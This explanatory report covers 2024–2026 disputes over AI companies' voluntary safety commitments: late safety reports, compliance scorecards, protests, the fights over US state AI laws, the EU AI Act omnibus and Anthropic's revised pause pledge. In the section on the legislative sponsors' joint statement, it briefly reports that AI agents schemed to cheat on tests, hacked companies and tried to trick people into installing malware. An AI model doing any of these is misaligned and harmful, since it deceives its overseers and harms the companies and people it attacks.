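The campaign group PauseAI, which wants a halt to frontier development, published a timeline of the episode. It said the late report violated only the spirit of the Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment. That is fair, because Google said it had done the tests in time and the promise set no deadline for publishing the results. PauseAI made a stronger charge about the promise to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in testing. Google's first report mentioned no outside testers, and its second mentioned some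 without naming them. When Fortune asked whether the UK's institute had been involved, Google did not answer.

Google eventually told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it. The Bletchley statement on testing was not binding, so Google broke no clear promise by waiting, but the British government had set up the institute largely to examine models before their release.

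OpenAI was equally late with Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. It published the safety report 22 days after launching the tool in February 2025, though it said it had tested the tool rigorously before launch. This delay may matter more than Google's because OpenAI's own assessment, quoted by METR, was that models like Deep Research, before safeguards, were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. For three weeks, people outside the company could use the tool but couldn't read the evidence on whether its safeguards were adequate.

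The third case is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had still not published a safety report for it. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but, unlike Google and OpenAI, had never signed the White House ones.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Three late reports are a small sample, and campaigners had reason to pick the worst cases. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a broader check. It scored 16 companies: the 15 that signed the commitments in 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

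The commitments don't specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. For each of the 480 pairs of company and question, the researchers searched what the company had published up to the end of 2024. The company got one point if those documents showed that the answer was yes, and none otherwise.

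The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, equivalent to 25 out of 30 points, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, took the top six places.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged about 54%. With three questions each, that is most likely 8 points out of 15, so even the companies that published something about their security left nearly half the questions unanswered.

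The zeros mean that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the 11 companies left their weights unguarded. Apart from promising to publish reports on new models, the companies had not agreed to make their compliance public, and they have good reasons to keep security measures private. A company that explains how it watches for disloyal employees helps those employees avoid being caught. Some companies may have shared information with the government that they could not release. Some of the 11 also largely use models that other companies build, so they have few weights of their own to protect.

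Wang and colleagues acknowledge all this, but they think most companies could have said more without revealing anything useful to a thief, as five of them did. The method can also overrate a company, because a convincing document earns the point whether or not staff follow it. OpenAI ranked first on evidence from the period when it closed two safety teams and one of their leaders accused it of putting products first, which shows that the score had little to do with the complaints being made at the time.

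The study has no earlier score to compare with, so it can't show that companies cared less about safety in 2024 than in 2023. It does weaken the case of any government that cites the commitments as evidence of safety. Nobody had built a way to check them, and public information was not enough to judge whether many of the promises had been fulfilled. The researchers suggested that companies report, within six months of making a promise, what they had done about it and whether they would have done it anyway.

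### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. In the week after the summit closed, The Midas Project (2025), a US watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

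Four more companies had signed by the end of 2025, bringing the total to 20, and 12 of the 20 had published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhang and colleagues also count those two as missing, for a total of eight, including all three Chinese signatories. Depending on the count, 30% or 40% of the companies had not kept the simplest promise made at Seoul, long after the deadline.

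Some published frameworks also left out the Seoul promise to halt. METR found that 9 of the 12 frameworks included conditions for halting deployment and 8 included conditions for halting development, while Cohere's included neither.

It is harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) reports that two companies have mostly implemented theirs, but this relies on the companies' own survey answers. A third was still implementing its framework, and the institute couldn't tell how far two others had got. The frameworks' wording adds to the difficulty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Google DeepMind's framework 10% for having outsiders repeat its tests, because the company said only that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needed them. Google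 could have kept that promise for Gemini 2.5 Pro without using any external evaluators.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three reasons why outside checks remain limited: most frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and there is no standard audit. It also notes that the frameworks rarely set numerical limits on risk, whereas the aviation and nuclear industries do. An inspector would find it much harder to judge whether a model gave "significant" help to a would-be poisoner than whether a reactor's estimated accident rate exceeds a set number.

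### Money, staff and incidents

Discussing Gemini 2.5 Pro, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, asked how much of Google's investment in AI was going into public safety and how much into computing power. Google's reply to TIME contained no figure. No leading developer regularly publishes its safety spending or safety staff numbers in a form that outsiders can compare across companies. The closest thing to a published figure is OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power for safety, which nobody outside the company can verify. Wang and colleagues could award a point for advancing safety research, but a small programme earned the same point as a large one.

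Even honestly reported figures would be hard to interpret without a common definition of safety staff. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, of whom 50 study how to control future models. It grows to 4,000, doubles that team to 100 and reclassifies 200 people who filter chatbot answers as safety staff. The company can report that its safety staff have grown sixfold, while a critic can reply that the share of staff studying how to control future models has halved, from 5% to 2.5%. Without published definitions, the claim that companies have moved money and people away from safety is neither proved nor refuted.

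Some campaigners look instead at the harm AI causes. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Wray, who runs an advisory firm that works on AI governance, takes this as evidence that safeguards are falling behind. But incidents could rise by 55% even if AI systems became safer. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, the number of incidents per use fell by more than a fifth. Journalists and researchers may also have become better at noticing incidents. The count is a reason to look at particular incidents, but it is very weak evidence of whether companies became more careless.

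Wray also cites a more useful finding from the Index, that developers report results on capability tests far more consistently than results on tests of responsible behaviour, such as fairness or safety. Greater use of AI can't explain that gap, because companies choose which scores to publish. The reason may be neglect, or a lack of agreement in the field about which safety tests are worth reporting. Either way, customers can compare two models on mathematics much more easily than on safety.

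### Protests, a letter and hunger strikes

Campaigners began taking these complaints to the companies' offices. On 30 June 2025, several dozen PauseAI supporters gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office and held a mock trial of the company for breaking its Seoul promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wanted Google to publish its safety reports on time and to admit the breach, but Google made no such admission.

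PauseAI's volunteers had more success with politicians. They emailed their representatives to ask them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which the group released on 29 August. Sixty parliamentarians had signed by then (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini*), and the number later reached 63. The signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne, the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

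PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) asks Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, so that calling the model "experimental" would no longer be a defence. It also asks Google to publish a timetable for its future safety reports and to state, for each release, which government bodies and independent testers took part and when.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, but it offered neither a timetable nor a new definition of deployment. It told TIME that the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro included the UK institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. That met part of the third request for one model, five months after the model's release. Google had withheld this information from Fortune in April, and its disclosure is the most concrete result of any of these protests.

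Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said the group was worried about other companies too but had targeted Google because DeepMind is based in London. He did not think better behaviour by Google would be enough. "Voluntary commitments are just not working," he said, and he called for regulation.

In September 2025 three men went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet sat outside Google DeepMind and asked Hassabis to state publicly that his company would halt frontier development if all the other major developers agreed to do the same. All three ended their strikes without getting what they asked for.

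The London demand was more carefully chosen. A company that races only because its rivals do would lose nothing by promising to stop if they all stopped, and would gain a good deal if they accepted. Refusing would suggest that it wanted to continue regardless. Hassabis's silence is harder to interpret. He may have rejected the idea, doubted that anyone could verify such a halt, or not wanted to negotiate company policy with two people on hunger strike outside his office.

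## Mid-2025 to 2026: campaigns against blocking, delaying or weakening AI laws

Campaigners in the United States had just defeated an attempt to suspend existing AI laws when PauseAI's Joseph Miller called for regulation in August 2025. Republicans in Congress wanted federal preemption, a law that would stop states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. In November, the European Commission proposed postponing and trimming the EU's AI Act before most of its requirements had taken effect.

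### The attempt to suspend state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill. One clause would have barred state and local governments from enforcing, for ten years, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The ban would have covered existing laws as well as future ones. It exempted criminal laws, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any comparable technology. A state could still have prosecuted someone who used a cloned voice for fraud, but it could not have required the company selling the voice generator to test it for misuse. The clause created no federal duties to replace the state ones.

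The opposition was unusually broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the clause, as did 260 state legislators from all fifty states. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked their own party's leaders to remove it. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media feared losing state rules on chatbots. Encode, a youth group formerly called Encode Justice, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted to protect the frontier AI bills then before the California and New York legislatures. On the right, Senator Josh Hawley and the broadcaster Steve Bannon saw the clause as a favour to big technology companies. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the budget bill, then said she hadn't known the clause was in it.

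Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. At the end of June he agreed on a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. It exempted laws on child safety and on people's likenesses, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Advocates objected that almost any rule with a cost might fail that test. Blackburn abandoned the deal and moved to delete the clause, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

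The margin exaggerates how much senators disliked preemption. Cruz voted for the deletion because, once his deal had collapsed, there was little point in backing a clause that was going to lose. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and were passing the budget bill without Democratic votes, so four defectors were enough to remove any part of it. That gave Republican governors and a few conservative senators much more influence than the safety groups had. The campaign probably helped to win over those Republicans and to persuade Blackburn that the exemptions were too weak, but it would have lost with only Democrats and safety groups behind it.

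### An executive order instead of a statute

Within five months, House Republican leaders were considering reviving preemption through the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a critical report from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Technology companies lobbied for the proposal with support from the White House's AI chief. Like the earlier version, it would have overridden most state AI laws without a federal framework to replace them. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called the proposal's failure the White House's second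 major defeat of the year on AI policy in Congress.

Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal a state's law, so the order relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trump also told two advisers to work with Congress on a preemption law that would spare state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own purchasing, according to DC Journal. The child-safety exemption addressed an objection that had helped defeat the June deal, but it applied only to the proposed legislation and did not limit which laws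 the task force could challenge.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US civil liberties group, opposed each of these steps. Its president, Alan Butler, wrote that Trump "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". He is right about the law, but a threat can influence states before any court rules on it. In Colorado, Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's AI Act, the 2024 anti-discrimination law. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the Act with a law that mainly requires notices, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits can't fully explain the change, because Colorado had been revising the law for a year and Polis already supported preemption. The White House also pressed Republican allies in states such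 as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and asked for a law by the end of the year. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) noted that the framework would shield developers from some lawsuits and create no new federal regulator. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, asked for comments on a draft statement that state laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

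In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the first serious attempt at a compromise by releasing a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

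Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their rules for businesses that use AI, their protections for children and their general laws. In November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published a summary that calls for "floor preemption". Under a federal floor, a state may be stricter than the national rule but not laxer. The 2025 clause set a federal ceiling, which also overrides stricter state rules.

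Under a federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, someone has to decide whether a state's rule is in fact stricter. Suppose a federal rule requires developers to publish an incident report within 72 hours, while a state rule requires a confidential one within 24. The state's deadline is shorter, but the public learns more under the federal rule, so a developer could plausibly argue in court that the state's rule is less protective.

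By early December 2026 Congress had passed no preemption law, as most of the coalition had asked. Blocking preemption was easier than passing it, which required a majority in both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Advocates have done worse outside Congress, because Colorado weakened its AI law anyway.

### The case for one federal rule

A developer trains a frontier model once and releases it everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for people who have no vote there. If twenty states each demanded their own audit of the same model, the developer would have to pay for all of them, which large companies can afford more easily than start-ups, and the public would learn little from the later audits that it hadn't learned from the first. A catastrophe would not be confined to one state, and a national regulator could hire experts and see classified intelligence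 that California's officials cannot. People who worry about human extinction have as much reason as the companies to want a good federal law.

Trump, Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce rely more on the economic side of this argument. S&P Global (2025) reported an estimate from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that a ten-year pause on state rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. Any such estimate depends on guessing which laws fifty legislatures would otherwise pass over a decade, and the group's members would benefit from a high one.

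The patchwork argument supports replacing state laws with a federal law, which neither attempt in 2025 would have done. It is also stronger for employment than for frontier safety. An employer operating in thirty states might well struggle with thirty definitions of algorithmic discrimination, but the frontier safety patchwork consisted of a few similar laws covering a handful of very rich companies. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) of TechFreedom, a think tank usually wary of regulation, argues that overriding state laws will take a bipartisan compromise. That will be hard to reach, since most House Democrats found even the June draft's three-year freeze with audits unacceptable.

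### What California and New York now require

Most of the frontier safety law that preemption would have displaced came from California. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in the bill he had vetoed a year earlier. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

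The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. These include the risk of a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outsiders took part in it. It must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. The law protects staff who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

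SB 53 addresses the late safety reports of 2025 by requiring the report by the time a model is released. Google could not lawfully repeat its delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro unless it could show that an "experimental" release was mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The law also gives some employees part of what the right-to-warn signatories asked for in 2024.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

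| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on training computation | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on unsafe releases | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
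| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | January 2026 | Never took effect | January 2027 |

Senator Scott Wiener also weakened California's SB 53 before the final vote by dropping a requirement for yearly independent audits from 2030. Unlike SB 1047, his vetoed bill, SB 53 has no release ban and doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. Some advocates had wanted courts to judge whether a model was safe enough, but SB 53 only lets them judge whether a company did what it had said it would do.

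That is still an improvement on the Seoul commitments, which nobody could enforce. But a company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so the fine alone would hardly deter a developer that expected to gain from being first. The greater deterrent may be the publicity, or the risk that someone suing over an accident could use a published breach as evidence.

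Campaigners kept frontier safety on the agenda after the veto, but their campaigning does not explain the form the law took. Newsom's academic advisers had recommended transparency, and Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. The concessions in both states removed the provisions that developers had fought hardest, which suggests that the companies' resistance limited how strict the laws could be.

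### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

While SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company, including Encode, The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit over its charitable mission, which allowed it to use subpoenas to seek evidence from outsiders.

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at his home. Calvin disclosed the subpoena in October and said OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said the company had asked for a list of everyone, including journalists, his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

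Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was coordinating them. He said broad requests for documents were normal in litigation. It was reasonable to ask about the funding of a group that had chosen to intervene in the case, and Musk had given money to the Future of Life Institute in its early years. Encode said it had received no money from Musk.

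Kwon's explanation accounts for the requests about funding much better than the one about SB 53. Messages between an advocate and a legislator about a safety bill would contain little evidence of who paid for a lawsuit, and some of the groups had taken no part in the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Encode refused to hand over its private communications, and Newsom still signed the bill. But a group with only a few staff has to spend time and pay lawyers to respond to a subpoena, even if it produces nothing. Other small groups may have concluded that criticising OpenAI can lead to legal bills, though nobody has measured whether they did.

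### The sponsors turn to the companies

By September 2026, the legislators behind the state laws had called on every frontier laboratory to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, which their own statutes didn't provide for (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes had sponsored the RAISE Act. Wiener also signed, as did Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, which had by then enacted its own frontier safety law.

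The sponsors cited recent reports of AI agents that had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. Under the framework, the laboratories would negotiate a common pace and let third parties verify it, until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. The sponsors said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, but insisted it would not replace government action.

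SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to disclose what they are doing, but don't limit how fast they go. Three years after the White House commitments, legislators who had turned voluntary promises into law asked developers for another voluntary promise, because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Their statement asks for independent verification, which is the right request if developers are caught in a prisoner's dilemma. However, it doesn't explain how anyone would tell that safety had caught up, and it sets no penalty for refusing.

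### The EU reopens the AI Act

European campaigners were defending a much broader law, the AI Act. It entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The largest group of duties applies to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, schools, policing or border control. Others are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift. Providers of both kinds must manage risks, keep records, test for accuracy and make sure a person can oversee the system. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the first kind and a year later for the second.

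On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to amend the Act before those dates. Its reasons were that the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet named the authorities to enforce the rules. It expected the bill to save businesses and public bodies about €297 million to €433 million. It carried out no impact assessment, saying the amendments were "technical in nature".

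Before the proposal appeared, 127 organisations accused the Commission, in Amnesty International's *Joint statement*, of a covert attempt to dismantle digital protections. In April 2026, as the Parliament and the governments of the member states were about to negotiate the final text, ARTICLE 19 and 40 other groups asked them to reject the whole bill. In a letter published by the digital rights network EDRi (2026), the groups argued that delaying protection from biometric identification and from AI in schools is not a technical change. They wanted the public register of high-risk systems restored in full, and they wanted equality bodies and similar watchdogs to keep their power to demand documents directly from companies. They also opposed weaker rules for medical AI.

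The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems were due to take effect.

| Subject | What the Commission proposed | What the final law says |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | Start once standards or other support tools are ready | Start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products |
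| Register of systems whose providers declare them not high-risk | No duty to register | Duty kept, but entries omit the reason and the countries where the system is on sale |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments encourage it, with no general duty on companies | Companies must take measures but need not guarantee any level |
| Sensitive data used to detect bias | Allowed for all systems where necessary | Allowed for all systems where strictly necessary |
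| AI in machinery | Stays under the AI Act | Moves to machinery law, with matching requirements due by August 2028 |
| Sexual images made without consent, and child abuse material | Not covered | AI systems that make them banned from 2 December 2026 |

The groups had asked the Parliament to reject the final text, but it approved the text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. In March, 569 members had backed its negotiating position and 23 had abstained, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Support had fallen, but members could have abstained because they thought the deal too weak or because they thought it too strict, so the drop can't all be attributed to the campaign.

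### What the campaign saved

The campaign had its clearest success on the register. A company whose system falls into a high-risk category can decide for itself that the system poses no significant risk, and so avoid most of the duties. The Commission's plan would have let it do so without telling the public through the register. Campaigners at Access Now argued that this would let careless providers undercut responsible ones. Critics of frontier developers worry about a similar race on a larger scale.

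In *AI Omnibus* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law credits civil society with stopping the deletion. The April letter can't have been the cause, because the Parliament and the governments had already restored the duty, which the letter welcomes. Earlier lobbying may well have mattered, but both institutions also had their own reasons to object, since inspectors would have struggled to find exempted systems that weren't on any list.

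The victory is also limited. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants might declare it low-risk because a manager makes the final decision. A rejected applicant could find the software in the register but not the company's reason, which she would need to challenge that classification. National authorities can still request the full assessment, so the omission mainly hurts journalists, researchers and the people the system affects.

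Campaigners lost completely on the delay. It lasts 16 months for listed uses and a year for products, and for some systems it is permanent. A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and having one unit on the market is enough to exempt the whole model. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 may therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis with ARTICLE 19, Amnesty and others, pointed out that the exemption gives companies a reason to rush products out before the deadline.

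The same analysis attributes the change on machinery to intense pressure from industry and the German government. Campaigners fear that machinery law will protect workers from physical injury but not address software that sets their pace or monitors them. The Act partly addresses that fear by separately listing systems for monitoring workers as high-risk. Industry did not get everything it wanted. Some companies had sought to remove the requirement that certain users of high-risk AI, such as public bodies, assess its effect on fundamental rights. The negotiators kept that requirement and left medical devices and toys under the Act.

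### The case for simpler European rules

Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had called for a pause to the EU AI Act two months before the Commission acted. He described the Act as "a source of uncertainty", Euronews reported. He argued that unclear rules slow the use of AI and raise costs for European firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, 'radical simplification' of GDPR*).

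The missing standards make this a serious point. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. Without a standard, a hospital supplier has to guess what an inspector will accept, and a small firm may decide not to sell the product. If the negotiators had failed to agree, the duties would have started in August 2026 with key standards and guidelines still unfinished, according to the law firm Linklaters. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that even the EU's data protection authorities accepted that some delay might be justified, though they warned against long periods without safeguards.

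EDRi and its partners answered that the Commission should have supplied the guidance and money to make the Act work. That was a fair criticism of the previous two years, but by November 2025 it was probably too late to finish the standards by the following August. A short delay with a fixed date was reasonable, and the negotiators did fix the dates, which removed the risk of an open-ended wait. But the late standards don't justify the rest of the bill. They are no reason to hide a company's grounds for exempting itself, and the expected savings are less than one euro per person in the EU.

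ECNL says the Commission's "reality check" meetings were mainly for companies and that the Commission never set up the advisory forum the Act provides for. This complaint about consultation is only partly right, because outsiders could comment through a public call for evidence on the wider digital package, which the Commission says drew 513 responses. They had much less chance to see evidence about the effect on rights, because the Commission treated that effect as unchanged.

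Parts of the final law strengthen enforcement. The Commission's AI Office gains sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The Omnibus also kept the duties on general-purpose models themselves, which had applied since August 2025 and are the part of the Act that matters most to campaigners on catastrophic risk. Rights groups lost the most, as they had when the British institute stopped working on bias.

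The ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, one of the law's two new prohibitions, owed more to a scandal than to the organised campaign. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban on "nudification" systems to the outcry over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which users had prompted to undress people in photographs. EDRi and its partners accepted that the harm was severe, but they feared the ban's wording could cover lawful sexual expression and objected to its late addition to a bill that was supposed to be technical. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two negotiators, said he was proud that the Parliament had fought for the ban.

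## 2026: companies weaken pause pledges, then propose a coordinated slowdown

While European negotiators were postponing parts of the AI Act, the largest AI companies were weakening their voluntary promises. Anthropic had published the first safety framework in 2023, and many other companies modelled theirs on it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the framework's promise to pause. Nine months later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed training the company's next model and outlined a law that would slow the whole industry.

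### Anthropic's promise before and after

Anthropic's old *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to guard it more strictly against misuse and theft. If the full safeguards weren't ready, the company could use temporary ones that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that either, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, though it expected to do this only rarely. It would also "pause training" of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

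Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic moved the most demanding safeguards to the recommendations and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, but only for "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

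| Situation when Anthropic's safeguards fall short | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay for as long as the lead lasts |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic lowers its own requirements and admits the overall risk | No promise to delay |

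The bottom row matters most in a close race, and it also shows that the old promise was weaker than many people thought. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces how that exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, extended it to any developer whose safeguards fell short. In 2026 Anthropic switched from strong default safeguards that it needed a reason to lower to weaker ones that it needs a reason to raise.

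Anthropic also loosened its security plans. The old policy required protection against theft by foreign states once a model could dramatically speed up AI development. The new policy makes that level of protection only a recommendation to the industry. The company kept its existing safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and on any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk but wants to continue partly because rivals would anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to press for regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the report. Since April, Anthropic has added that it may also pause in other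 cases. In the July version of the policy, it says it "would strongly consider" doing so, but it does not promise to.

Anthropic could therefore publish a report admitting that its model is dangerous and release the model anyway. That is hard to reconcile with the promise to halt that it made at Seoul in 2024, though the Seoul text let companies change their approach if they explained why, and Anthropic did so at length. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic can fairly answer that it rewrote a promise before having to keep it, as its own rules allowed. But this also confirms what critics of voluntary commitments had been saying, because a promise gives the public little protection if a company can withdraw it just before it becomes hard to keep.

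### Does stopping alone help careless rivals?

Anthropic argued mainly that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that had paused could no longer do useful safety research. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

An example with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are equally likely to be first to build a very powerful system. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if the careful developer is first and 10% if the careless one is, so the overall risk is 6%. If the careful developer stops, the careless one is certain to be first, and the risk rises to 10%.

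But a pause may also change what others do. Williams and Freund argue that it would have been a credible signal of danger and could have pushed governments to act. If a pause had a 50% chance of leading governments to impose the careful developer's safeguards on its rival, the risk in the example would fall back to 6%. If the chance were higher, pausing would be the safer choice.

In the announcement of its new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that governments had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussion of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". Campaigners had been making the same complaint about governments for two years, but Anthropic gave it as a reason to reduce its own commitments.

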